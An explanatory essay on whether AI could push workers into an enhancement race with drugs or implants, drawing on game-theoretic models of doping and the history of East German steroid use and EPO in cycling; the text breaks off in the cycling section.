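# Competitive pressure on humans to enhance themselves to keep pace with AI

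## What an enhancement race is and why AI might start one

In an enhancement race, competitors enhance their bodies or brains because others do or might, so much of the advantage cancels out while the drawbacks remain. Doping in sport is the best-documented example. As AI takes on more mental work, some people fear that workers will enter a similar race, taking drugs or accepting brain implants to stay employable.

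Suppose an analyst at an insurance company hears that three colleagues take a prescription stimulant to get more work done. Software now does the routine part of the job, and the manager expects a week's work in two days. The analyst is healthy, sleeps well and would rather not take anything. But the next layoffs will be based on output, and if the three colleagues keep up their pace, the analyst will rank last. An implant would present the same choice, except that it would require surgery to put in and possibly to remove. The pressure comes from what the colleagues do, without anyone ordering the analyst to take the drug, and if the analyst gives in, the next colleague will feel slightly more pressure to do the same.

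### Enhancement, doping and positional goods

An enhancement is an intervention that raises a healthy person's capacity above its normal level, through drugs, devices, genetics or other means. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosophers Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) use a similar definition that also covers wholly new capacities, such as a magnetic sense. They point out that an enhancement need not be desirable, either for the person who has it or for society. Better sweat glands would qualify, for example, though few people want them. The neutral wording is useful because a race can consist of enhancements that work as intended and still leave everyone worse off.

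Medical treatment does not count as enhancement. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh for LIFE magazine. Arbaugh was paralyzed from the neck down when, on January 28, 2024, he became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The implant reads signals from his motor cortex and lets him move a cursor by thinking, which restores something he had lost. The same hardware would be an enhancement in an analyst if it raised a capacity above normal.

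The line between enhancements and ordinary tools is less clear. Musk has argued that phones and computers already form a "tertiary layer" on human cognition, and on that view everyone with a phone is enhanced. Here, a chatbot counts as a tool because its user can close it after work and has no side effects from it, whereas a drug or an implant acts on the person. Headbands that read brain signals fall somewhere in between.

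Doping is enhancement in sport by substances or methods that the rules prohibit. The analyst's colleagues may be breaking drug laws, but they are not doping, because insurance work has no such rules.

A positional good, a term from the economist Fred Hirsch, is something whose value depends on having more of it than others, such as rank or a scarce job. Absolute benefits, such as better health or new knowledge, are worth having even if everyone else has them too. Suppose ten analysts compete for two promotions, and a pill raises anyone's output by a tenth. If one analyst takes it, that analyst may overtake a colleague who would otherwise have been promoted. If all ten take it, the same two are promoted and all ten live with the side effects. But if the extra output means fewer errors in customers' policies, the customers benefit, and the pill may be worth taking despite the side effects.

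Most marketable enhancements probably have both positional and absolute benefits, so the balance between them matters more than the label. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) argues that if enhancements keep improving quickly, each enhanced cohort risks losing out to the next in competition for important social goods, and people could be obsolete by their early twenties. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race" and concludes that it may be rational to prohibit enhancements whose positional disadvantages outweigh their absolute advantages. This argument depends on continued rapid improvement in enhancements.

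### Five claims in one worry

The fear about AI and enhancement joins five claims:

1. AI raises the standard of work that people must meet to stay employable.
2. Some enhancements give a healthy person an edge in that work.
3. The payoffs push people to adopt those enhancements, including people who wish that nobody would.
4. The modifications change what the modified people value.
5. Agreements to abstain fail.

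Each of these claims can be true while another is false. AI could raise the standard of work while no pill or implant helps anyone meet it, in which case people lose jobs and no race begins. An enhancement could be so effective and safe that everyone gladly adopts it. Workers could compete to enhance themselves for years without changing their values, or change their values without any competition. A rule that people obey could stop a race even if every incentive favored it. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and the existing evidence is stronger for some claims than for others.

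Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reported in November that employees feel pushed to use AI even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. This is good evidence of pressure but rather poor evidence of a rising standard, since a tool that slows people down does not raise what they can deliver. It does suggest that workers will adopt something just to be seen keeping up. This sort of pressure can also arise without AI. Critics of proposals to enhance researchers with drugs, writing for the University of Cape Town (2025), describe an "academic arms race" in which publication counts and grants stand in for success while workloads grow and resources shrink. In Britain, the Academy of Medical Sciences, British Academy, Royal Academy of Engineering and Royal Society held a joint workshop because they saw too little debate about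 enhancement at work, and it led to their report *Human enhancement and the future of work* (2012).

Whether enhancements give an edge depends partly on biology. Bostrom and Sandberg ask of any proposed enhancement why humans have not already evolved that way. One plausible answer is that the environment has changed. The brain makes up about 2 percent of body mass but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce but matters little where food is plentiful. An intervention that spent more energy on thinking might therefore help an analyst today even if it would have hurt a hunter-gatherer. A labor market rebuilt around AI could again change which traits are useful. This reasoning gives less support to drugs that cut sleep, because sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does. An edge is therefore plausible in principle,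 but it has to be shown for each drug or device.

The claim about payoffs is easy to confuse with the fact that many people take stimulants. Alex Skopic, in Current Affairs' *A Society That Runs on Stimulants is Badly Broken*, argued in August 2026 that people around the world use caffeine, amphetamines and other drugs just to survive their working hours. Heer (2026), in *Society Runs on Stimulants*, checked the numbers and found one misleading. Skopic had written that 21.6 percent of Americans "now" work more than 40 hours a week, but that share was down from 27.9 percent in 2005 and 24.8 percent in 2015. So longer hours cannot be the simple explanation for stimulant use, at least in the United States. Tired people may also drink coffee without competing with anyone, whereas a race requires that people take the drug because of what rivals do. Game-theoretic models of doping specify when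 that happens.

In *On Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in the Workplace and Conflicting Societal Domains*, Pustovrh, Mali and Arnaldi treat the modern workplace as a niche to which people adapt, possibly by taking drugs. They ask which capabilities that niche promotes and which it may weaken, on the premise that human beings are, or should be allowed to be, more than productive. For example, a worker who takes a drug to care only about the task at hand might earn a promotion but no longer care about the things they wanted it for.

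Haiden (2022), in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, argues that competition between states blocks global rules on enhancement because no authority above the states can enforce them. A profession or a single country might still maintain its own rules, though it would have to contend with competitors abroad.

### Who urges people to merge with AI

Musk has made the best-known case for enhancement as an answer to AI. In a 2018 interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* summarizes, he said he expected digital intelligence to far exceed biological intelligence. He argued that humans pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and that the same could happen to people. He proposed a "symbiosis" with AI through an implant, which he said would also keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence.

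Musk's later argument is about bandwidth. In August 2024 he said an AI would get bored waiting for people without implants, who communicate at a few bits per second: "It's like talking to a tree." Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat*, reports the remark and Musk's plan to treat damaged neurons first and move on to "augmentation" of healthy people once thousands have used the implants for years at low risk. 陈 (2026), in *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！*, gives the text of a September 2026 interview with Chinese state television in which Musk named biological enhancement as a frontier for the coming decade. In the interview, Musk put peak human output at about 100 bits per second, compared with trillions between computers, and said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines.

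By those figures the gap is at least ten billion to one. An implant that multiplied human output a thousandfold would still leave it at ten million to one, so implants won't let people match a computer's speed. The argument is stronger as a claim that they would help people tell machines what they want. Musk has since tied success less closely to keeping pace. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes how he recast an old warning, that humanity may be only the small program that starts a larger one, as a possible success if superintelligence spreads beyond Earth.

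Others have reached similar conclusions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merge with AI was probably the best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence program, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the futurist has become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain-computer interface that needs no surgery. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, hopes that AI will become an extension of its user instead of a coworker "that you desperately try to keep up with", and has joined a company that trains models to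 turn brain signals into text.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Zoltan Istvan, who writes about transhumanism, called enhancement an imperative in a 2023 article in The Hill, *We should embrace transhumanism; our survival could depend on it*. Istvan compared humanity to an athlete who improves to stay formidable in competition.

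Most of these arguments set humanity against machines, but the analyst is competing with three colleagues. If implants keep people safe from a superior intelligence, the benefit is largely absolute and wide adoption is good. If they mainly determine which analyst keeps the job, the benefit is positional. One device could do both. However, in the Chinese interview Musk also expected robots to make goods so abundant that money would lose much of its meaning. In that world, fear of losing a salary would lead few people to have surgery.

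### Who warns against it

Torres (2026) gives the fullest recent warning in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, an essay in The Nation. Torres asks who would own the computers that ran digital minds and who would get to merge, and answers that the rich would never let the masses join them. The evidence is mostly about the character of the rich, such as their gated communities, bunkers and plans to leave for Mars. This is weak support for saying "never", since companies often do well by selling widely and Musk says he wants the opposite. The argument also points away from a race, because Torres fears that most people would be excluded from merging, rather than unable to refuse it, as the analyst fears.

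Torres also asks how much of the person who wanted the advantage would still be there to enjoy it. Altman has said he would love to merge with AI by uploading his mind. An uploaded mind would have no body and could share memories and personality traits with other minds until the boundaries between individuals became porous. Torres concludes that such beings would be a new species. Pills and headbands are far less drastic, but the same question applies to them.

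The technology columnist Komando (2026), in *Musk wants a chip in your skull*, wants implants for every paralyzed patient who could use one, and counts 21 people with a Neuralink device so far. Komando's objection is more practical: the people investing the most in enhancement already control the feeds, AI systems and data centers that everybody else depends on. An analyst who needed an implant to stay employed would depend on its maker as well as on the employer.

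### Why sport supplies most of the evidence

Istvan's athlete is an awkward example, because sport prohibits many of the drugs and methods that an athlete might use to stay formidable. Those prohibitions also make sport useful for studying enhancement races. Athletes have taken drugs to win for more than a century, long enough for races to start, spread and sometimes slow down. The rules specify which substances and methods are banned. Stopwatches and tape measures record performance, so researchers can look for a drug's effect in the results, which is much harder to do with an analyst's judgment. Penalties are public, so researchers can estimate what an athlete risks by doping and compare it with what the athlete could win.

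The comparison with sport may mislead because a medal is valued almost entirely for ranking its winner above others, while work also produces things that other people use. It may also mislead because athletes compete with one another, whereas workers who enhance themselves may still lose their jobs to a machine that improved faster.

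## Why rational competitors dope: the game-theoretic models

The simplest model of doping has two athletes, one prize and one drug. Haugen (2004) used it in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* to work out what athletes would do if they cared only about their own expected winnings. The paper formalized Gunnar Breivik's 1987 argument that athletes can end up doping even when all of them would prefer a clean sport.

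### Two equal athletes

Suppose two equally good skiers, Ada and Bea, race for a prize worth *a*, including money, sponsorship and fame. Before the race, each secretly decides whether to dope. If both dope or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one dopes, she wins for certain. Testers catch a doper with probability *r*, and she loses *c* if caught, so her expected sanction is *rc*.

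Ada doesn't know what Bea will do, so she considers both cases. If Bea stays clean, Ada expects *a*/2 from staying clean and *a* − *rc* from doping, so doping is better when *rc* is below *a*/2. If Bea dopes, Ada gets nothing by staying clean and expects *a*/2 − *rc* from doping, so doping is better under the same condition. Whenever *rc* is below *a*/2, then, doping is Ada's dominant strategy, the choice that is best for her whatever Bea does.

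Bea reasons in the same way, so both dope. Neither could then do better by changing her own choice alone, which makes this pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. With a prize of 100, an exposure cost of 300 and a detection probability of 0.1, the expected sanction is 30 and the payoffs are as follows, with Ada's first:

| | Bea stays clean | Bea dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada stays clean** | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
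| **Ada dopes** | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

Both skiers dope and expect 20 each, although they would expect 50 each if neither doped. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each player has a dominant strategy, yet both would be better off if neither followed it. If the detection probability rises to 0.2, the expected sanction becomes 60. Against a clean rival, doping then brings 40 and staying clean brings 50. Against a doped rival, doping brings −10 and staying clean brings 0. Staying clean is now the dominant strategy, and each skier expects 50.

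The skiers' behavior changes at a detection probability of one in six. At 0.16, just below that threshold, both still dope and expect a payoff of only 2 each. Every increase in testing up to the threshold lowers their expected payoffs without changing what they do. Haugen therefore warned that anti-doping work with little or no effect can leave athletes worse off than none at all.

The value of *r* is the chance of being tested multiplied by the chance that the test detects doping. In *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, a computer simulation of doping over many periods, a regular test catches a doped athlete 20 percent of the time. An athlete who faces such a test at every second race has an *r* of 0.1, as in the table. The simulation also lets laboratories retest stored samples as their methods improve, so the risk of being caught for doping at a single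 race keeps growing after it ends.

Leadbetter (2020), in *Doping in Sport*, a doctoral thesis in economics, calculates how often tests must catch dopers to deter them if the only penalty is losing the prize to the runner-up. Against a clean rival, a doper keeps the prize with probability 1 − *r*, where *r* is the detection rate, while a clean athlete wins it half the time. If the drug has no other drawback, *r* must therefore exceed one half. Leadbetter considers that rate unattainable for many drugs.

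In the basic model, the whole loss in the table comes from the sanction. With no testing, both skiers dope and still expect 50 each, because the drug does them no harm and their advantages cancel out. To describe a competition that would hurt people even without a ban, the model needs a separate term *h* for damage to health, subtracted from a doper's payoff whether or not she is caught. Doping is then dominant when *rc* + *h* is below *a*/2. If *h* is 20 and nobody tests, both skiers dope and expect 30 each.

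### A favorite and an underdog

Real rivals are rarely equal. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) models two athletes, one more likely to win than the other. Each loses a fixed amount by doping, which covers harm to health, money spent and a dislike of cheating. The same drug helps the underdog more, because the favorite's chance of winning has less room to rise.

Suppose Ada now wins 80 percent of clean races against Bea, the prize is 100, and a doped skier still always beats a clean one. Against a clean Bea, doping raises Ada's chance of winning by only 20 points, from 80 to 100 percent. Against a doped Bea, it raises her chance by 80 points, from 0 to 80 percent. Bea gains 80 points from doping against a clean Ada and 20 points against a doped one.

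If doping costs less than 20, each athlete dopes whatever the other does, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If it costs more than 80, neither dopes. Between 20 and 80, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When both are clean, Bea wants to dope. Once Bea dopes, Ada wants to dope too. The drug then gains Bea too little to be worth its cost, so she stops. Ada can then stop too, and both are clean again. Unequal athletes can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma if doping costs little enough, so Berentsen's claim in the introduction that only equals do is a little too strong.

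In the middle range, the only equilibrium is one in which each skier dopes with a probability that makes doping and staying clean equally good for the other. Let α be the drug's gain for a favorite whose rival is clean, β the corresponding gain for an underdog, and *e* the cost of doping, all as shares of the prize. The favorite dopes with probability (β − *e*)/(β − α) and the underdog with probability (*e* − α)/(β − α). At a cost of 45, Ada dopes 58 percent of the time and Bea 42 percent. Although Ada dopes more often, her chance of winning falls from 80 to 73 percent. After the cost of doping, her expected payoff is about 47 instead of 80, and Bea's is about 8 instead of 20. Berentsen proves that the chance to dope does not make either athlete better off in any equilibrium of the model.

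A doper can also lose to a clean rival if the drug is weaker. In an example from Leadbetter, the favorite wins 90 percent of clean races, and a doped underdog has an even chance against a clean favorite. Doping costs 35 percent of the prize. The underdog dopes six times in seven and the favorite once in seven, so a clean favorite beats a doped underdog in about 37 percent of all races. A sport could thus have mostly clean champions and a great deal of doping among the athletes they beat.

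### Fining winners more than losers

Berentsen then added testing. Under the Olympic rules of the time, anyone who tested positive faced disqualification and a penalty that didn't depend on where they finished. For a range of cases with unequal athletes, Berentsen finds that both dope when the penalty is low, and that the underdog stops first as it rises. At higher penalties both dope some of the time, then only the underdog does, and finally nobody does. The underdog starts again because testing also lets her win by finishing second to a favorite who fails the test.

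False positives can also make it impossible to set a fine that deters doping without driving clean athletes out. Suppose a test catches a doper 20 percent of the time and wrongly accuses a clean athlete 10 percent of the time. Ada wins 90 percent of clean races for a prize of 100, and the drug costs nothing to take. If both are clean, Bea expects 17.1 before any fines, partly because Ada sometimes fails a test unjustly. If Bea dopes, she expects 80 before fines. On average, she pays 10 percent of the fine when she is clean and 20 percent when she dopes, so the fine has to exceed 629 to deter her. But if the fine were above 171, she would expect to lose money by competing clean and would withdraw.

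Berentsen's solution is to make the fine depend on rank. Suppose testers fine only a winner who tests positive. A clean Bea rarely wins, so false positives cost her only 1 percent of the fine on average. A doped Bea always beats a clean Ada, so she still expects to pay 20 percent of it. A fine of 350 is then enough to deter doping. Bea expects 13.6 if she stays clean and 10 if she dopes, and Ada also does best by staying clean. The scheme works even when the test can barely tell dopers from clean athletes, because doping makes an athlete more likely to win and so be subject to the fine.

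It also needs fewer tests than a uniform fine, as long as the winner's fine can rise. Where the law or a lifetime ban caps penalties, Berentsen finds that sparing the loser can still save tests, though not always. The weakness is that an honest champion can still expect to be fined. In the example, a clean Ada expects to pay 31.5 for an offense she never commits, which is close to a tax on winning. It is hard to imagine athletes accepting this, and the model's only condition is that Ada still prefers being the favorite to being the underdog.

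### A whole field of athletes

*The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) extends the two-athlete game to any number of equally able athletes and any list of prizes. In the model, the dopers take the top places in random order, and the clean athletes take the remaining places, also in random order. A doper therefore expects the average of the top prizes minus the expected sanction, while a clean athlete expects the average of the remaining prizes.

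Having *k* dopers is an equilibrium when no clean athlete wants to start doping and no doper wants to stop. If T(*k*) is the average of the top *k* prizes and B(*k*) is the average of the rest, the first condition holds when *rc* is at least T(*k* + 1) − B(*k*), and the second holds when *rc* is at most T(*k*) − B(*k* − 1).

If prizes fall by equal steps, each rival who dopes lowers an athlete's average prize by half a step, whether or not that athlete dopes. The gain from doping is therefore always half the gap between the first and last prizes. For ten athletes with prizes of 90, 80, 70 and so on down to 0, that gain is 45. Everyone dopes if the expected sanction is below 45, and no one does if it is above. With two athletes and a single prize of *a*, the threshold is *a*/2, as in Haugen's original game.

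Most sports pay the winner far more than the runner-up, and then the result is no longer all or nothing. With ten athletes and a single prize of 100, all dope if the expected sanction is below 10, because even the tenth doper's share of the prize covers it. No one dopes if it is above 90, because a lone doper would raise her expected winnings only from 10 to 100. Between those limits some dope and others don't:

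| Expected sanction | Athletes who dope | Each doper expects | Each clean athlete expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | no one is clean |
| 15 | 6 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 95 | 0 | no one dopes | 10 |

At 30, a fourth doper would expect 25 in winnings and lose money, so the stable number of dopers is three. Everyone is worse off than in a clean contest, where each would expect 10. At 60, however, the lone doper expects 40, much more than in a clean contest, and so would have good reason to oppose stricter testing. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, since the best choice depends on what the others do.

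The table does not show which three athletes dope. Equal athletes who decide in secret have no obvious way to settle that, so each may randomize. At an expected sanction of 30, each would dope with a probability of about 32 percent and expect a payoff of roughly 0.3, compared with 10 in a clean contest, because sanctions would cancel out nearly all of the prize's value.

Haugen and colleagues also show that the uncertain range grows with the number of competitors. With a hundred athletes and one prize of 100, it runs from 1 to 99. They suggest that smaller contests may be easier to keep clean, and worry about cross-country skiing, which has moved from staggered starts to mass starts that leave more skiers with a chance of winning. They are wary of recommending flatter prizes, because steep prizes make athletes try hard, which spectators want to see. In an earlier model, from *Doping in Sport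 and Competition Design*, doping also becomes more tempting as prizes grow more unequal, or as the season gets longer and includes more competitions.

Haugen and colleagues' condition gives a different result when the contest is about avoiding last place. Suppose nine of ten competitors receive 100 each and the last receives nothing. If no one dopes, each expects 90, and doping would add only 10. If everyone else dopes, a competitor who abstains comes last and receives nothing. If the expected sanction is between 10 and 90, universal abstinence and universal doping are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what competitors expect each other to do. The insurance analyst who fears ranking last before a round of layoffs is in this kind of contest, where a credible promise that colleagues will abstain could be more effective than a heavy penalty.

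### When athletes can stay away

Leadbetter considers a version in which the athletes first decide whether to enter, and entering takes time and money. Suppose entry costs each of the ten athletes 4 and the contest has a single prize of 100. In a clean contest each expects to win 10, so all ten enter and come out 6 ahead on average. If the expected sanction for doping is 5, they all dope and still come out 1 ahead on average.

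If the authorities raise the expected sanction to 8, ten doped athletes would expect only 2 each, which doesn't cover the cost of entry. Two therefore stay home, and the other eight enter and dope. At an expected sanction of 20, only four enter, and all four dope. No clean athletes remain in the contest, although the fall from ten dopers to four might look like progress in the statistics. Doping stops being worthwhile only when the expected sanction passes 90, and then all ten athletes enter and race clean.

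Leadbetter also worries that weak sanctions could leave a sport to the athletes who mind doping least, because young athletes with the strongest objections are probably the first to choose another career. This goes beyond the calculation, which assumes identical athletes, but it is plausible.

Differences in rules between countries create another kind of unfairness. Italy, Austria, France, Australia and Germany have criminal laws against doping, while most countries rely on sporting penalties. Brachner (2020), in *Sanctions vs. Convictions*, adds this difference to the two-athlete game. If the prize is 100 and Ada faces an expected sanction of 60 while Bea faces one of 30, Ada stays clean even when she is sure that Bea dopes. Ada then loses the race and has an expected payoff of 0, while Bea's is 70. Brachner also compared speed skaters' personal best times and found weaker peak performances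 where countries had adopted such laws. This fits the model, although few of the skaters came from those countries.

*The Undesirable Consequences of Doping Regulations* (Music, 2020) found that giving every country the same rules may increase doping. It used a different kind of contest, in which an athlete's chance of winning depends on their share of everyone's total effort. In this model, stricter rules could also raise the profits of athletes who dope. Results like these depend heavily on how a model relates effort and drug use to winning, so they are better read as warnings than as forecasts.

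### How much depends on the assumptions

No drug guarantees victory, and use of a weaker drug is easier to deter. If a drug raises an athlete's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to 60 percent and the prize is 100, an expected sanction above 10 is enough to deter its use. A drug that guaranteed victory would require one above 50. Athletes respond to the effect they believe a drug has, so a useless pill with a great reputation would create the same incentive to dope as one that works. Authorities who exaggerate a drug's power to show how unfair it is may therefore make its use harder to stop.

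The models differ on who dopes when athletes vary in ability. *The Doping Threshold in Sport Contests* treats sport as an all-pay auction, in which everybody pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. Athletes know their own talent but not their rivals', and only those above a certain level of talent dope. Leadbetter also uses an auction, but athletes know one another's ability and compete for several prizes. In that model, the best and worst athletes tend not to dope, while those near the cutoff for a prize do. A skier who is sure of a place on the Olympic team gains little from a drug, but one who might just miss the team could gain a career. If there are ten funded places, at most ten athletes dope in Leadbetter's model.

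Both patterns probably occur, depending on where the large jumps in reward are. Testing only medalists would miss much of the doping that Leadbetter's model predicts.

The models so far account for conscience only as part of the fixed cost. *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered* (Eber, 2008) added norms of fair play to Haugen's game. In Leadbetter's version, an athlete feels guilty if she dopes against a clean rival, but not if the rival dopes too. If guilt lowers her payoff by 30 in the first table, where the expected sanction is 30, doping against a clean rival brings 40 instead of 70, which is less than the 50 she gets by staying clean. Doping against a doped rival still brings 20, compared with 0 for staying clean.

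The game is now a stag hunt. Both skiers staying clean is an equilibrium, and so is both doping, because each skier wants to do whatever the other does. Ada stays clean only if she thinks the probability that Bea is clean is above two thirds. If she has no idea and assumes even odds, doping is the safer choice, with an expected payoff of 30 against 25. Leadbetter adds that staying clean is riskier still because a clean athlete who loses to a cheat also feels cheated, and that players in experiments with such games tend to settle on the safer choice. So although norms of fair play make a clean sport possible, they don't make it likely.

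It also matters whether athletes can convince one another that they are clean. Dimant and Deutscher (2014), in *The Economics of Corruption in Sports*, point out that they have no credible way to do so, since dopers make the same claim. If everyone believes that everyone dopes, athletes who would rather not may start. Ben Johnson, the sprinter who lost his Olympic gold medal in 1988 after a positive test, later explained that his coach had told him "everybody on my level was doing it". That is a good reason to dope in a stag hunt, but it would make no difference in Haugen's original game, where doping is the better choice whatever the others do. The quote is weak evidence of what Johnson thought at the time, since an athlete who has been caught may just be making excuses.

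Surveys give some support to the idea that athletes weigh the benefits of doping against the risks. Leadbetter describes one by Huybers and Mazanov, who asked sportspeople when an imaginary athlete called Kim would be most likely to dope. Fast improvement, money, health effects, the risk of getting caught and the consequences all mattered a great deal. Where Kim had heard about the drug mattered less. The important factors are roughly those in the models, although people may reason more coolly about an imaginary athlete than about themselves.

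### Hard training has the same payoffs

*The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) replaces the drug in the original game with training. Two equal athletes choose whether to train, at a cost of *C*. If only one trains, she wins. If both train, each wins half the time and both bear the cost. Training is dominant when *C* is below *a*/2, but both athletes would be better off if neither trained. Mathematically, this is the doping game when exposure is certain and has a cost of *C*. Haugen finds the same structure in better diets, new running shoes and more expensive coaches. Top athletes keep having to do things they would rather not do to stay in the competition.

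Haugen thinks most of the economy is unlike sport. The dilemma arises only when the prize is worth more than twice the cost of competing for it, which means a return above 100 percent, and ordinary firms in competitive markets rarely earn that much. Haugen expects more such dilemmas as work comes to resemble sport, with a few online stars earning enormous sums. But the argument about returns concerns a firm's whole investment, while an employee considering a pill weighs its price and risks against the value of a job. If a cheap pill helps someone keep their job, it could easily meet the condition even in a business with thin profits.

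If training and doping have the same payoffs, the reason sports reward training but punish doping must lie outside the game. Health is an obvious candidate, but at best it justifies banning particular dangerous drugs, and perhaps some training methods. Drugs can damage the liver or raise the risk of a stroke, but training injures people too, and a mild stimulant may do less harm than years of overtraining.

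The effect on people outside the contest is more promising. Haugen gives the example of oil producers, who would all earn more if they agreed to pump less. Their failure to agree hurts them but benefits everyone who buys fuel. Training may be similar, since it tires the athletes but gives spectators a better race. Berentsen concludes that doping never increases welfare, but the model counts only the athletes' payoffs. By that measure, training would never increase welfare either.

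Doping might also make races faster, but it seems to drive spectators away. Dimant and Deutscher report that cycling lost television viewers in most European countries because of its scandals, and that its German sponsor Telekom stopped supporting the T-Mobile team after media attention peaked in 2007. It is hard to know how much of that loss came from the drugs rather than the lying, and spectators might feel differently about a drug that the rules allowed and everyone took openly.

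Another difference is that doping is secret, mostly because it is banned. A skier can watch her rivals train and decide how much more to do, but she can't see what they inject. Honest athletes have to guess, and the stag hunt shows how guessing can lead them to dope. Allowing the drug would remove that uncertainty, along with the sanction, but the harm to health would remain and might increase if athletes competed by raising their doses. If a drug did no harm at any dose, the model would give no reason to ban it, because Ada and Bea would both take it and each would still win half their races.

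## How doping races have run in practice

The skiers Ada and Bea each decide alone whether to dope, and each bears the consequences. Many real athletes have had less say. Coaches, doctors, team directors and officials made many of the decisions that led to doping in East Germany's steroid program, in professional cycling after the hormone EPO arrived, and under a Russian scheme to hide positive tests.

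### Steroids and the East German state

Anabolic steroids are testosterone and related drugs that build muscle. Athletes began using testosterone early in the Cold War, probably because their countries wanted to demonstrate superiority, according to *Sex differences in elite track and field performances*. Strength athletes in many countries, notably the United States, were already using steroids when East German sports doctors began giving men the steroid Oral-Turinabol in 1966. East Germany went further by giving steroids to women as it prepared for the 1968 Olympics.

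Much of what is known about the program comes from *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997). Franke, a cell biologist, and Berendonk, a former Olympic discus thrower, collected secret doctoral theses and reports to the Stasi, the state security service. One document describes a woman shot-putter who had already trained for almost 14 years. In 1968, taking two tablets a day for 11 weeks added about 2 meters to her throws. The next year she could not reach 18 meters without the drug but threw 20.10 meters with it. By 1972 her highest daily dose had risen from 15 to 35 milligrams, but her best throw was only 12 centimeters longer.

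This is better evidence than the total gains that Manfred Höppner, the program's chief physician, reported to the Stasi in 1977, because the doctors compared the same athlete on and off the drug. Höppner wrote that steroids had helped women shot-putters improve by 4.5 to 5 meters within four years, and men by 2.5 to 4 meters. Some of that improvement must have come from four years of training.

Rivals could see signs of East Germany's doping. At the 1976 Olympics, East German women won 11 of 13 swimming events, and journalists asked why the swimmers had such deep voices. Steroid use by women spread to other Eastern Bloc countries and, from the mid-1970s, to the West. East Germany also learned about drugs from the West. In an account published by the civil-rights group Humanistische Union (2021), the former sprinter Ines Geipel says that Höppner told his Stasi handler about growth hormone,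 which he knew of from the Western press, and that the drug was in the country for testing just under four weeks later.

By 1974 East German officials needed steroids to keep their athletes competitive as long as even a few rivals took them, but laboratories were starting to test for the drugs at major events. The ruling party adopted a secret plan that made doping a regular part of training and paid for research into new drugs and ways to pass the tests. Weak testing helped turn scattered drug use into a national program. *State-sponsored doping in GDR elite sport* also attributes this centralization to growing competition and more frequent testing.

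After a star shot-putter tested positive in 1977, every East German athlete had to give a urine sample before traveling to an event with doping controls, and anyone who failed stayed home. The laboratory in Kreischa that ran these checks was helping athletes avoid detection while holding International Olympic Committee (IOC) accreditation as an anti-doping laboratory.

Each year the program treated more than 2,000 athletes preparing for international events, as well as many juniors. Swimmers received steroids at 14 or younger. In several events women took larger doses than men, and the leading woman in one sprint event took up to 1,460 milligrams a year, more than double the leading man's dose. Estimates of the number affected over the life of the program run as high as 15,000, most of them minors.

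The athletes bore the damage to health. Doctors recorded masculinizing changes in girls and women and other side effects, some of which required surgery or medical treatment. Many of these doctors told the Stasi that they considered it unethical to give the drugs to young girls, but they continued to do so. *Long-term effects of doping with anabolic steroids during adolescence* adds that the sports system also separated children from their homes and exposed them to harsh trainers. This makes it hard to tell how much of the psychological harm came from the drugs alone.

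A talented woman who refused steroids had to give up competitive sport, although some women who took the tablets did refuse testosterone injections. Berendonk proposed testing athletes outside competitions soon after the 1968 Games, but sports authorities took almost two decades to adopt the idea. After they introduced the tests in 1989, results in women's throwing events fell sharply. The best javelin throw of 1996 was more than 10.5 meters short of the 1988 world record. Franke and Berendonk attribute the decline to the tests, even though the tests were imperfect. But the East German state collapsed at almost the same time, so we can't tell from the results alone how much each contributed.

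### EPO and the professional cyclist

EPO (erythropoietin) makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Cycling already had a long history of drug use when EPO arrived. Endurance athletes of the 1890s took strychnine, cocaine and other stimulants, which no rule prohibited, and one former cyclist recalled that people still didn't see doping as a bad thing in the early 1980s. Marty, Nicholson and Haas (2015) collected such testimony in *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* for an independent commission set up by the UCI, cycling's governing body.

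Riders say EPO arrived in the late 1980s or early 1990s. It is unclear who used it first, but doctors did much to spread it. Francesco Conconi, an Italian doctor, received more than 2 million euros from Italy's Olympic committee for doping research, and further money from the IOC to develop a test for EPO, which he never produced. According to the commission, he was supplying EPO to leading cyclists at the same time. Prosecutors charged him with sporting fraud, but the time limit ran out before the case was decided.

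The IOC banned EPO in 1990 and the UCI followed in 1991, but neither had a test until 2000. Riders' impression was that EPO improved their performance by 10 to 15 percent, and studies of aerobic capacity found increases of a similar size, around 8 to 12 percent. For comparison, the first two riders in the 2003 Tour de France finished 61 seconds apart after three weeks.

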